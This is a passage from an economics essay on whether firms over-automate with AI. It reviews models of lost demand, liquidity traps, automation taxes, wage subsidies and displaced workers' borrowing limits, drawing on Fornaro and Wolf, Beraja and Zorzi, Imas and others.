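But the firm pays the other 0.8 to an AI supplier, which pays it out to staff, shareholders, chip makers and power companies. The model holds outside spending at 10 however much the AI industry earns, so it leaves out anything these people buy from the sector. In the example, a displaced worker cuts her spending on the sector by 35 cents for every dollar of her old wage. If the people who received that dollar instead, including AI suppliers and integration engineers, spent 35 cents of it on the sector, total spending on the sector would not change and there would be no over-automation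 wedge, whatever AI costs.

The figure would be 1.4 cents for the insurers and 63 cents for a whole economy in which workers spend 90 percent of their income and recover 30 percent of a lost wage. Whether the new recipients spend that much depends partly on where they live. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) treat AI as an input imported from suppliers with market power, and find that a country can end up worse off if the suppliers' profits do not return to its economy.

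### Why investment matters

Wealthy owners may well consume less than 63 cents of an extra dollar, but the rest still counts as demand if somebody invests it. When an owner deposits a dollar in a bank and a haulage firm borrows it to build a warehouse, the dollar goes to builders and steelmakers. If owners consume 20 cents of each extra dollar, another 43 cents of investment would keep total spending level. The people who save and the firms that build are usually different, though, so extra saving normally leads to extra investment through a fall in interest rates, which persuades firms to borrow more.

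AI companies have so far been eager to invest. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, examines how that investment affects workers. A typical campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion to build and then employs between 50 and 150 people. The average American worker uses about $700,000 worth of buildings and equipment, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman argues that the evidence so far shows data centres displacing other investment. If so, savings can return to the economy as spending on data centres, but that spending may do little to raise the incomes of displaced workers, and the real loss in the example depends on those incomes.

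Owners can also spend more before any profits arrive, because their shares have risen. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, judged that this wealth effect had supported American spending more than AI companies' own investment had. He considered the wealth effect more fragile than the investment, because a fall in share prices would reverse it.

Too little saving can also be a problem. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages, which pays for the economy's machines and buildings. When software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers to write new code, so wages eventually fall and people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point, while the physical capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. With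 a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off. Such an economy therefore needs more saving, not the extra spending that would help an economy short of demand.

### When demand could collapse

Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, asks under what conditions AI would shrink an economy. He begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts, and no more. When self-operating nets replace the fishermen, the fishermen pick coconuts instead, and cheaper fish may even leave them better off. Once a machine can pick coconuts too, the workers earn nothing and so buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but they produce only the 200 that the owners want.

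Benzell pointed out in the Empiricrafting interview that poor people could, in principle, employ themselves. On the island, the workers could catch fish for one another, though they might not catch many without nets.

In Imas's numerical example, workers receive 60 percent of income before AI and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. Spending that does not depend on income is 38, and total output is 100. AI then cuts workers' share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. People already have most of what they want, so spending that does not depend on income rises only to 40, and output falls to about 52.

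Imas's own numbers do not support his conclusion that workers' share of income would have to collapse for output to fall. If the other spending rises only from 38 to 40, output shrinks as soon as workers' share drops below about 57 percent. If it rose by 43 percent, as the lower prices allow, workers' share could fall to about 37 percent before output shrank. The result depends mostly on how quickly people run out of things to buy and on his assumption that nobody invests the savings.

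He relaxes that second assumption too. Investment is 15 percent of output before AI and would have to exceed 50 percent afterwards to keep output at 100. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to raise investment that much, output drops to about 37. The drop is deeper than in the earlier case because firms with few customers also stop investing.

This happens only if income moves to people who spend much less of it, those people already have nearly everything they want, nobody borrows their savings, and the central bank and the government fail to respond. Imas thinks this combination is very unlikely. He expects people to keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel, and to pay for exclusive goods partly because others cannot have them. The difference in spending habits is also uncertain. Benzell suspects that the rich spend a smaller share of their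 income in any one year but not necessarily over their lives.

In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel interviewed Imas and Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, and asked Imas about the CitriniResearch scenario. Imas said the scenario would require owners' demand to hit a hard limit, so that they wanted nothing more at any price, and their savings to stay out of investment. Patel found it absurd that people would invent extremely capable AI and then not want to build more data centres to run it. Imas added that the economy's capacity did not grow in the Great Depression but would grow with AI, and that it is hard to get a shrinking economy out of abundance. Trammell had objected that the conditions in Imas's essay were implausible, and Imas replied that the essay was meant to show this.

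Trammell argues that people may not run out of things to buy, because they keep inventing new ones. An economist in medieval Mongolia who imagined much greater wealth might have thought that people would soon have enough yurts, yoghurt and horses, and would spend the rest on singers. But people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. The argument is more reassuring about total demand than about jobs, because Trammell expects much of the future spending to go to new goods that machines make.

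Imas found mass unemployment in the CitriniResearch scenario more plausible than a shrinking economy, since people who lose their jobs quickly may not find others quickly. The case against a collapse in demand is strong, but firms can automate too much without one. In the seven-firm example, output does not fall, but there is still a real loss because displaced workers produce less than they used to.

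### How much more people buy when prices fall

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that nobody can tell from a technology alone whether it will create or destroy jobs, because that also depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Fertiliser takes over no farm worker's task, but it reduces farm jobs because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. Cash machines took over one of the bank teller's tasks, but the number of tellers grew because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Albrecht uses the cash machine as an example of how automation creates work, but Tadepalli adds that the iPhone later let customers bank from home, so banks needed fewer branches and tellers.

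Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a job market in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. The simulation has 300 people looking for work and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, and firms hire the cheapest applicant who can do the job. They also replace a worker with AI if doing so would save more than the cost of firing her. Fofanah varied the elasticity of demand across runs, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent.

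| Elasticity of demand | Positions without AI | Positions with AI | Added unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 245 | 291 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 250 | 312 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 263 | 349 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 277 | 367 | 0.3 |

AI fills about a third of the jobs in every row. When demand is very elastic, firms create enough new positions for people to keep their jobs, and the 0.3-point rise in unemployment is too small to distinguish from zero. When Fofanah stopped firms from adding or cutting positions, AI raised unemployment by 23.7 points. At an elasticity of 2, firms' expansion therefore prevents more than four fifths of the job losses.

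Cheaper AI also raises unemployment less in this simulation. It adds 4.1 percentage points, compared with 9.2 when AI costs as much as a person. At that higher cost, firms have no reason to dismiss anyone, but they expand less, and AI still fills many of the openings because it never stops applying for jobs or turns one down to wait for better pay. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, however, cheaper AI leads to more automation because firms cannot expand.

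Every elasticity in the table is above 1, so Fofanah did not test any product with inelastic demand (an elasticity below 1). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that buyers spend a fixed total whatever the price, which implies an elasticity of exactly 1 and is more pessimistic than anything in the table. That assumption may be about right for customer support or bookkeeping, or it may be much too pessimistic. Imas told Patel that economists lack good data on these elasticities.

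The simulation shows how many people lose work but not whether their lost spending does harm, because its customers' demand does not depend on how many people have jobs. Wages are also fixed, and Fofanah describes the parameters as stylised, so the 7.2-point figure is not a forecast for any real economy.

### Slow adjustment

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply in their November revision that the externality can persist while the economy is slow to adjust. If the single period in the seven-firm example lasts ten years, and a displaced worker earns 30 percent of her old wage for two years and all of it for the other eight, she recovers 86 percent of her old wage over the whole period. Competing firms would then automate 0.69 of their work. The rate that maximises their joint profit would be 0.63, and the best rate for firms, workers and customers together would be 0.56. Firms would still automate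 too much, though by less than before, and in this case society does gain from a good deal of automation.

Slow re-employment alone is not enough to make firms automate too much. Something must also stop existing workers' pay from falling when AI becomes a cheaper alternative. A worker who expects to earn 0.30 elsewhere would rather keep her job at 0.50. If she could offer to do so, her employer would not spend 0.95 on replacing her. It would automate only the tasks that cost less to automate than the lowest wage she would accept, and it would waste no resources. She would still be poorer, but her employer would gain whatever she gave up.

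## When automation causes a slump, and what central banks and budgets can do

Most wages and many prices are slow to fall, so a drop in spending lowers output and employment, even at firms that have not automated. The central bank or the government can prevent this by getting others to spend more.

### What has to replace the missing spending

Suppose automation moves 2 percent of GDP from worker households with an MPC of 0.5 to owners with an MPC of 0.1. Workers cut their spending by 1 percent of GDP and owners raise theirs by 0.2 percent, so consumption at first falls by 0.8 percent of GDP.

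If nobody makes up the difference, firms sell less and pay out less income. Suppose workers bear 60 cents of each dollar of lost income and owners bear 40. Together they cut their spending by another 34 cents, which lowers other people's incomes. Over all these rounds, output falls by about 1.2 percent.

Extra investment worth 0.8 percent of GDP would prevent this. In an economy that invests 18 percent of its GDP, investment would have to rise by about 4.4 percent. The central bank can encourage that by cutting interest rates, which also leads households to borrow and spend more. If a cut of one percentage point raises spending by 0.5 percent of GDP, rates have to fall by 1.6 points. The government could instead buy goods worth 0.8 percent of GDP, or borrow 1.6 percent of GDP and give it to worker households, who would spend half of it.

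Central banks cannot cut interest rates much below zero, because savers would rather hold cash. This limit is called the zero lower bound, and an economy that needs a rate below it is in a liquidity trap. If the rate in the example starts at 1 percent, a cut to zero replaces only 0.5 percentage points of the missing 0.8 percent of GDP. Successive rounds of lost income turn the remaining 0.3 percent into a fall in output of about 0.45 percent.

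Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus the inflation they expect. When people expect 2 percent inflation, an interest rate of zero is a real rate of −2 percent, so a central bank with a higher inflation target can cut the real rate further.

### Taxes on choices that lower spending

Economists worked out the case for corrective taxes in a liquidity trap by studying debt. *Liquidity Trap and Excessive Leverage* (Korinek and Simsek, 2014) models impatient households that borrow from patient ones while credit is easy. When lending limits later tighten, the borrowers have to cut their spending to repay their debts. Each repaid dollar goes from someone who would have spent most of it to someone who saves most of it. Interest rates must then fall until the lenders spend more. If rates cannot fall far enough, output and everyone's income drop. Borrowers don't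 consider this effect when they take out loans, so a limit on debt, combined with suitable transfers, can make everyone better off.

If interest rates are free to fall, the case for limiting borrowing disappears. Heavy borrowing still lowers the later interest rate, but this pecuniary externality cancels out because lenders lose what borrowers gain. In a liquidity trap, the interest rate cannot fall, so output falls instead.

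Farhi and Werning (2016), in *A Theory of Macroprudential Policies in the Presence of Nominal Rigidities*, prove the much more general result that when the outcome falls short of the ideal, taxes or subsidies on financial choices can almost always improve it. Their model allows any number of people, goods and future circumstances. Some prices are sticky, and the central bank may face a limit such as the zero lower bound or a fixed exchange rate.

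The right rates depend on how depressed the market for each good is and on how much of an extra dollar each person would spend on it. With a single depressed good, Farhi and Werning's formula for the subsidy on money that a person sets aside for the slump reduces to

1/(1 − mτ) − 1

where m is the person's MPC and τ is the share of the good's price that society would gain if firms made one more unit. If unemployed people would happily make something worth a dollar for 70 cents, τ is 0.3. The subsidy is then about 18 percent for someone with an MPC of 0.5 and 3 percent for someone with an MPC of 0.1. At full employment τ is zero, and so is the subsidy for both.

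Neither pair of economists considers a tax on technology, but their reasoning should apply to one, because a firm that automates also moves income from people who spend more of it to people who spend less. In the example above, each dollar that moves from workers to owners lowers output by about 61 cents. If 30 percent of the value of that output is a real loss, the harm is about 18 cents per dollar moved, and an automation tax should charge that amount. If the central bank can replace the lost spending, the charge should be zero.

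Many central banks have limited freedom to respond. Farhi and Werning point out that a single interest rate cannot correct several sticky prices and wages at once. A country that uses the euro cannot cut its own interest rate, even if automation hits it harder than its neighbours. The case for a corrective tax is therefore weaker when monetary policy is free to act, but it does not always disappear.

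### A model of an AI slump

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) applies the idea directly to automation. In the model, production requires many tasks, and AI raises the share of them, J, that machines and software can do. Firms automate every task they can, so owners of capital receive a share J of national income and workers receive 1 − J. Workers spend everything they earn. The owners are the richest tenth of the population, who value wealth for its own sake and save a larger part of their income as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly.

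In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, mostly within a few years. Once firms have built the capital they need, the economy can produce 10 percent more than before. But if the central bank holds the real interest rate where it was, output ends up at

0.40 / 0.43 = 0.93

of its starting level, a fall of 7 percent.

Workers spend exactly what they earn, so owners' income has to come from owners' own consumption and from investment. At an unchanged real interest rate, owners want to consume and invest the same amount as before, so their income stays the same. Output therefore shrinks until the owners' 43 percent share is worth as much as their 40 percent share was before. The whole loss falls on workers, whose income drops by about 12 percent. In the model's solution, employment falls by about 13 percent.

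Even firms that automate can lose sales. A firm that automates a task can charge less and win more business, but total spending in the economy is 7 percent lower. The firm sells less than before unless automation cuts its costs by more than about 7 percent. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity".

The depth of the slump depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend every dollar they earn. If workers spent 50 cents of an extra dollar and owners spent 10 cents, and investment did not change, the same shift of 3 percent of income would lower output by only about 1.8 percent.

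### What monetary policy achieves

Fornaro and Wolf then let the central bank set whatever interest rate keeps everyone employed. Output now rises by 10 percent instead of falling by 7. Workers lose at first, because their share of income shrinks before firms have built much new capital. In the long run their share falls from 60 to 57 percent, but total income grows enough to make them about 4.5 percent better off than before AI.

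In the model, this requires a real interest rate only about 0.8 percentage points lower than at the start. That is a small cut for such a large change in output, and it would probably have less effect in a real economy. But the slump would probably also be smaller, since real workers do not spend every extra dollar.

Keeping everyone employed also raises inflation at first. Automation reduces the number of tasks for people, so firms will employ everyone only if real wages fall. Since employers rarely cut nominal wages, prices have to rise instead. If the central bank doesn't allow this inflation, unemployment goes up. Later, as firms build more capital, rising productivity brings inflation slightly below target. Before he became chair of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, Kevin Warsh argued that AI would push inflation down. Fornaro and Wolf expect AI to raise inflation in the early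 years if it displaces many workers but raises productivity only a little.

The lower bound on interest rates becomes a problem later. The rate that keeps everyone employed rises at first, because firms are investing heavily, and then falls below its starting level. In the basic model, it starts at 5.5 percent and never comes near zero. To produce a liquidity trap, Fornaro and Wolf assume that safe bonds pay 5 percentage points less than other investments, so that the central bank's real rate starts at 0.5 percent, and that this real rate cannot go below zero. Full employment would eventually require a rate of about −0.35 percent, which is lower than the central bank can set.

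This trap arises only under narrow conditions. If people expected 2 percent inflation, the central bank would have plenty of room to cut, since the real rate could fall to −2 percent. Korinek and Simsek likewise find that a higher inflation target makes liquidity traps less common.

Lower interest rates may also encourage firms to automate more. In *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), Fornaro and Wolf built a model in which monetary policy affects how firms choose between machines and workers. Their 2026 model doesn't include this effect because its firms already automate everything they can.

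### What budgets can add

Fornaro and Wolf suggest a wage subsidy to employers, or an equivalent cut in labour taxes, which owners pay for in their model. A subsidy of 5 percent of wages would bring workers' share of income back from 57 to 60 percent and would cost owners 3 percent of national income.

The subsidy helps with both of the central bank's problems. It lowers firms' labour costs, which holds prices down in the early years, and it gives more income to people who will spend it, which matters once interest rates have reached their floor. In such a liquidity trap, the extra spending also encourages firms to invest. At full employment, the subsidy discourages investment because the central bank has to raise interest rates to make room for the workers' extra consumption. Fornaro and Wolf therefore want governments to set the subsidy with care. They also assume it is too small to change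 how much firms automate.

They call their own numbers "highly speculative" and do not predict a slump. The model includes a tax on owners that does not change their behavior, and no real government has such a tax.

### The investment boom comes first

Companies have to spend money before AI can replace anybody. They train staff and reorganise work, while their suppliers build data centres. In *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) build a model around this spending and fit it to American data from 1984 to 2019. As in Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers spend all their income and owners save.

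When a new technology raises firms' long-run potential productivity by 1 percent, they invest about 7 percent more in training and reorganisation. This takes people away from making goods, so measured productivity at first falls by about 0.4 percent. Hours worked rise by 1.4 percent, workers earn and spend more, and inflation goes up before the technology has raised productivity much.

If the central bank fights inflation aggressively, hours worked rise by only 0.6 percent, and inflation rises by about 0.2 percentage points less. Firms adopt the technology almost as quickly as before, because they would gain little from it without the training and reorganisation.

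Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also try a version in which the new technology replaces labour and raises capital's share of income. Consumption and inflation still rise at first, which they contrast with Fornaro and Wolf's slump. But Fornaro and Wolf get their slump by holding the real interest rate fixed, and they also find an early investment boom when the central bank keeps everyone employed. An early boom does not rule out weak demand later, because spending on adoption will eventually slow while workers may go on receiving a smaller share of income.

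The American economy in late 2026 looked more like a boom than a slump. The Fed raised interest rates in September for the first time since 2023. At its October meeting it kept them at 3.75 to 4 percent and described growth as strong (Gioino 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). Consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent in a year, or 2.6 percent excluding food and energy. Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem* (2026) partly blamed AI investment for pressure on the prices of chips, electronics, labour and, in some places, energy. The war in Iran was also pushing prices up, so the figures cannot show how much of the inflation came from AI.

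According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), forecasters expected yearly capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027. The 0.8 percent of GDP in the earlier example would be roughly $250 billion in an economy the size of America's, so the expected increase is about three times what would be needed to replace it.

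Spending on data centres has risen, but total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of American GDP since 2018 because investment in housing and other buildings has fallen. AI has therefore added less to total demand than that spending suggests. High interest rates are one reason people are building fewer homes, so if demand weakened and the Fed cut rates, home building would probably partly recover.

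Higher interest rates may do little to slow AI. Randy Kroszner, a former Fed governor, told Marketplace that he doubted another half a percentage point would have much effect on AI investment. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan found something similar in data from large American banks. From early 2023, credit for investment grew about 6 percent more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though the interest rates on their loans rose 0.4 percentage points more. However, these firms faced unusually strong demand and mostly sold the technology to others, so their borrowing is weak evidence of how interest rates affect a firm deciding whether to replace its own staff.

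How a central bank responds to faster productivity growth also depends on whether people expect it. Barlevy, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy*, simulated ten years in which productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than usual. If people see the growth coming, they immediately spend more in anticipation of higher income, and the central bank has to raise its rate by about 0.5 points. If the growth surprises them every year, inflation falls and the central bank can cut its rate by about 0.75 points. The results hold up when a third of households can spend only what they currently earn. The model does not include machines taking income away from workers, so it does not test Fornaro and Wolf's argument.

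The boom could also end in a slump even if automation replaces no workers. In a simulation by Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, firms invest because they expect a productivity gain within a year, but the gain does not arrive. The firms cut their investment, workers earn and spend less, and output and inflation both fall. An automation tax would not help in this slump, because it happens when firms stop spending on automation. With rates at 3.75 percent or more, the Fed would have considerable room to cut.

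### An automation tax as a fallback

Fornaro and Wolf do not study an automation tax, but one can add a limit on automation to their equations and compare it with the other policies. The table shows long-run changes from the position before AI, using the version of their model in which the real interest rate starts at 0.5 percent.

| Policy | Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Employment |
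|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rate stays at 0.5% | 43% | −7.0% | −11.6% | 13% below full |
| Real rate cut to zero | 43% | +2.2% | −2.9% | 6% below full |
| Zero rate and a limit on automation | 41.7% | +5.4% | +2.5% | Full |
| Zero rate and a 0.9% wage subsidy | 43% | +8.6% | +4.1% | Full |
| No lower bound, rate cut to −0.35% | 43% | +10.0% | +4.5% | Full |

When the interest rate is stuck at zero, stopping automation at 41.7 percent of tasks instead of 43 percent raises output and restores full employment, while owners' total income stays the same. Each firm gains by automating the last few tasks, but all of those gains come out of other firms' sales. A tax high enough to make automating those last tasks unprofitable could have the same effect, if the government returned the revenue.

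A small wage subsidy works better still, leaving both workers and owners with more than they would have under the limit, even after owners have paid for it. A limit brings demand back into line with what the economy can produce partly by giving up some of the extra production, whereas a subsidy or a lower interest rate raises demand and keeps the productivity gain. This reason for preferring the other tools does not depend on the exact percentages, which are not very reliable because they assume that workers spend everything and that taxing owners does no damage.

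The tax is also hard to time. Korinek and Simsek argue that a slump caused by debt is best prevented while people are still borrowing. An automation tax would also have to come early, because automation is hard to reverse. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, interest rates are above their starting level and inflation is high in those early years. A government would therefore have to tax automation during a boom because it expected a liquidity trap years later, whereas it can introduce a wage subsidy once the slump has begun.

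In an overheated economy, lost demand becomes an argument against a corrective tax. With inflation above target, as in America in late 2026, moving income to people who save more of it takes some pressure off prices. A tax might still cool the economy by discouraging investment in AI, but that would be a different reason for the tax.

An automation tax is therefore a fallback remedy for slumps. It makes most sense where interest rates are likely to be stuck for years or the country has no central bank of its own, and where the government also cannot get more money to workers another way. The last condition is hard to meet, because a government able to tax automation would have the revenue for at least a small wage subsidy.

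## Displaced workers who cannot borrow as a second reason for too much automation

Firms can automate too fast even if wages fall freely, the central bank keeps everyone employed, and no firm worries about its rivals. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that this happens because displaced workers take a long time to move to new occupations and cannot borrow against their future earnings in the meantime.

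### Income that arrives too late

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year until software lowers what employers will pay for bookkeeping. She lives on $20,000 for a year while she retrains, and then earns $45,000 in a new occupation. She wants to borrow against her future pay, but banks rarely lend to people between jobs. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, a dollar this year is worth as much to her as $2.25 next year. The firm's owners can borrow and lend at, say, 2 percent, so a dollar this year is worth only $1.02 next year to them.

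If employers automated a little less this year, a displaced worker's income might be $1,000 higher, at the expense of the firms' owners. She would gladly pay them back $1,020 next year, leaving them no worse off. (The firms would also lose what that automation earned, but firms automate until the last bit earns next to nothing.) She cannot make this deal because employers, like banks, would not accept her promise to repay.

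A fall in wages is a pecuniary externality, but its welfare effects do not cancel out here because automation reduces displaced workers' income in the years when they need it most. Firms have no reason to consider this. The gains from automation also come late, since firms pay for the technology first and output rises fully only after displaced workers have settled into jobs where they are more productive. In an early draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2021) described firms as "effectively too patient".

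The argument requires both slow job changes and limits on borrowing. If the bookkeeper could start her new job the next day, she would be $5,000 a year poorer but would have no reason to borrow. A worker whose income never recovers also has no reason to borrow, because she has no higher future income to borrow against. This argument for slowing automation therefore does not apply to her, however large her loss.

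### A tax in place of a loan

A government could solve the problem by giving or lending displaced workers enough money to get through the transition. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that it can do this fully. It would have to know who had lost income to automation, and the taxes needed to repay the debt could leave other households short of cash or push the poorest into default. They therefore look for the best policy available to a government that cannot remove the borrowing limits, called the second-best policy.

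In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government can tax automation, and it can tax or subsidise moves between occupations, for example through retraining credits or rules that cost people part of their pension when they move. Slowing automation raises displaced workers' income in the early years. It also hurts workers in other occupations, because automation makes their labour more valuable by making the rest of production cheaper. The government can compensate these workers by letting fewer displaced workers move into their occupations, which keeps their wages up. This lowers displaced workers' income later, when money matters less to them, so the two policies together work like a loan to people who cannot borrow. Beraja and Zorzi prove that this combination can make displaced workers better off without making the others worse off.

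The tax alone leaves some people worse off. Beraja and Zorzi test whether it is still worthwhile by weighting people's welfare so that a permanent transfer of income from one group to another counts as neither good nor bad. A government with these weights does not want to redistribute, but it still taxes automation because of the timing of workers' incomes. The reason for the tax disappears once displaced workers have changed occupation and new entrants have chosen other careers, because incomes are then steady.

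### How much a slower pace is worth

Beraja and Zorzi fit a more detailed model to the American economy from 1980, when 56 percent of workers had routine occupations. In the model, wages in those occupations end up about 36 percent below wages elsewhere, and half of that gap opens within 15 years. Workers who change occupation are unemployed for just under four months on average and lose 18 percent of their productivity. They can draw on savings but cannot borrow. The income of workers who start in automated occupations falls relative to other workers' for about four years, then partly recovers over the next three decades.

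Without a tax, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. Under the best policy, this takes 22 years. The policy raises the price of investment in automation by about 5 percent at first and by 6.5 to 7 percent after a decade. The increase then falls to nearly zero by year 25.

The average gain is worth 0.20 percent of consumption, or $100 a year to a household that spends $50,000. Workers who start in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while workers in other occupations lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. When Beraja and Zorzi vary their assumptions about savings, job changes and how fast the technology wears out, the average gain stays between 0.19 and 0.29 percent.

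The 4 percent welfare gain that still circulates comes from a working paper by Beraja and Zorzi (2022). In its abstract, they also claimed important gains "even when the government implements generous social insurance policies". Olson (2022) reported at the time that the speed of automation "should be cut in half", but the published result is a cut of about a quarter. In the journal abstract, Beraja and Zorzi write only of "meaningful welfare gains" and no longer mention generous insurance.

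| | October 2022 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Years to reach half of final automation, no tax | 20 | 16 |
| Years to reach half of final automation, best tax | 46.5 | 22 |
| Average welfare gain | 3.8% | 0.20% |
| Real interest rate | 4% | 2% |
| Yearly rate at which people discount the future | 10.2% | 4% |
| Labour's share of income before automation | 64% | 85% |

Beraja and Zorzi also changed other assumptions, including how the cost of automation changes over time and how easily one occupation's output can replace another's, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which change mattered most. But the estimated gain fell nineteenfold, so its size is much less certain than its direction. The published figure is more credible because that version reproduces how American wages in the two groups of occupations actually diverged.

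AI could make the gain larger or smaller. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains when wages diverge faster than they did after 1980, which could happen if AI spreads quickly. But they point out that language-based AI affects skilled, better-paid people, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or factory workers.

### When social insurance is generous

The claim about generous insurance rested on a one-off payment of $10,000 to every worker in an automated occupation. In the October 2022 version, Beraja and Zorzi found that the payment alone raised welfare by 0.3 percent, the tax alone by 3.8 percent, and both together by 3.9 percent. The tax therefore kept nearly all of its value when the government also made the payment. It is hard to call the payment generous. It was the most that an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade would allow, but it was only about 15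 percent of average yearly earnings, and the displaced workers' incomes took decades to recover.

The published model already includes progressive income taxes and unemployment benefit worth 40 percent of previous pay, so the automation tax's gain of 0.20 percent comes on top of these. Beraja and Zorzi also calculate how large a wage top-up would help displaced workers as much as the tax does. The average worker in an automated occupation would need $19,116 in today's money, less than a third of a year's pay. Across the workforce this comes to about $1.1 trillion, roughly 40 times what the existing trade programme would cost over the same period.

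Beraja and Zorzi take this as a sign that the automation tax would be costly to replace. But most of the $1.1 trillion is a transfer from taxpayers to displaced workers, not a cost to society. The cost to society is the economic damage done by the taxes that fund the transfer, which could be far smaller. By their reasoning, the automation tax would have no purpose if transfers were large enough to keep every worker from hitting the borrowing limit. How useful it would be under a generous welfare state therefore depends on how close transfers come to that level.

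### Who gains in the long run

Beraja and Zorzi's reason for a tax disappears in the long run. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) considers only the long run. In its model, households have either high or low skills, cannot insure themselves against losing their skills, and save by owning capital. Prices are flexible, so the economy has no Keynesian shortage of demand. What households can spend and save depends on who earns the wages and who owns the profits from automation.

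In Bayraktar's model, firms choose the most profitable level of automation. He computes how much the economy produces, consumes and owns once it has settled, under two sets of assumptions. In the adverse scenario, automation displaces many low-skilled tasks, makes it harder to acquire skills and wears out existing capital faster. In the productivity-led scenario, automation raises productivity more and these harms are smaller. He also recomputes the adverse scenario with different assumptions about skills, holding the level of automation fixed. The table compares each result with that of the same economy without automation.

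| Scenario | Output | Consumption | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | −22% | −51% | −20% |
| Adverse, but automation does not affect who gains skills | +7% | −29% | +6% |
| Adverse, but automation helps people gain skills | +30% | −7% | +14% |
| Productivity-led | +44% | +18% | +63% |

None of these rows is an estimate of what AI will do. Bayraktar takes some inputs from data, such as the 1.67 ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled workers' earnings. But he assumes, without an estimate, how automation affects people's chances of gaining skills, and changing that one assumption turns a 22 percent fall in output into a 30 percent rise.

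He also has no direct estimate of how much faster capital wears out. In the adverse scenario, the share of capital that needs replacing each year rises from 6 to 19 percent, so the economy spends about a third of its output on replacing capital, up from a ninth. This is the main reason consumption falls by 29 percent in the second row even though output rises.

Who owns the profits from automation has little effect on these totals. In the adverse scenario, raising domestic households' share of those profits from zero to 60 percent increases consumption by only 1.5 percent and capital by 3 percent. The effect is small because the profits are only about 2 percent of output after firms have paid for the technology. Wages and skills matter much more, particularly for the poor. Even in the productivity-led scenario, low-skilled households with few savings consume 17 percent less than they would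 without automation.

A tax that stopped all automation would double consumption in the adverse scenario and cut it by 15 percent in the productivity-led scenario. Bayraktar ranks outcomes with an index that adds low-skilled workers' wages to a share of total consumption, but he states that comparing the level of automation that ranks highest with the level firms choose "has no efficiency content". His model therefore does not show that firms automate too much. It also leaves out the years of adjustment, when the workers in Beraja and Zorzi's model need help.

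Bayraktar applies a version of the index to the United States in 2026. Using data on share ownership and spending, he calculates that shareholders consume an extra 1.6 cents for each dollar of profit from AI. He then assumes that workers in general gain 0.5 cents and that the most exposed workers lose 2.5 cents. The total is −0.4 cents, which would put the country slightly on the adverse side. But the total could be anywhere from −1.9 to +1.6 cents within the ranges he considers reasonable for the two wage assumptions.

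### Borrowing limits and lost sales compared

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, excess automation hurts firms' owners as well as workers, so the owners would benefit from a well-designed tax. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the harm falls on displaced workers and the tax lowers the value of firms, so a government that imposed the tax based on their argument could expect businesses to oppose it.

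The borrowing argument also does not depend on competition for customers. Beraja and Zorzi model all production as a single firm that takes wages and interest rates as given, so no rivals lose sales when it automates. The argument depends instead on whose money the firm invests. The richest tenth of American households own nearly 90 percent of company shares, and they can wait for returns. Beraja and Zorzi suggest that the problem would be smaller if workers had seats on company boards.

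Better insurance can remove either problem, but each needs a different kind. A loan is enough for the bookkeeper who will soon earn $45,000 again. It would not restore the sales that firms lose over the whole period, because she would have to spend less later to repay it. Restoring those sales would require replacing her lost income.

The two arguments differ most over how long a tax should last. Beraja and Zorzi's tax lasts about 25 years because displaced workers eventually recover. If they never recovered, the borrowing argument would give no reason for a tax, whereas the lost-sales argument would justify a permanent one. The tax for lost sales is also much higher. In the example with seven firms, it is 0.30 per task, as much as the AI itself costs, while Beraja and Zorzi's tax never exceeds 7 percent of the price of the investment. Since many governments already subsidise business equipment,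 a temporary cut in the subsidy could be enough to achieve the effect of Beraja and Zorzi's tax. They cite South Korea's reduction of its tax credit for automation as an example.

### High wages and machines that save little

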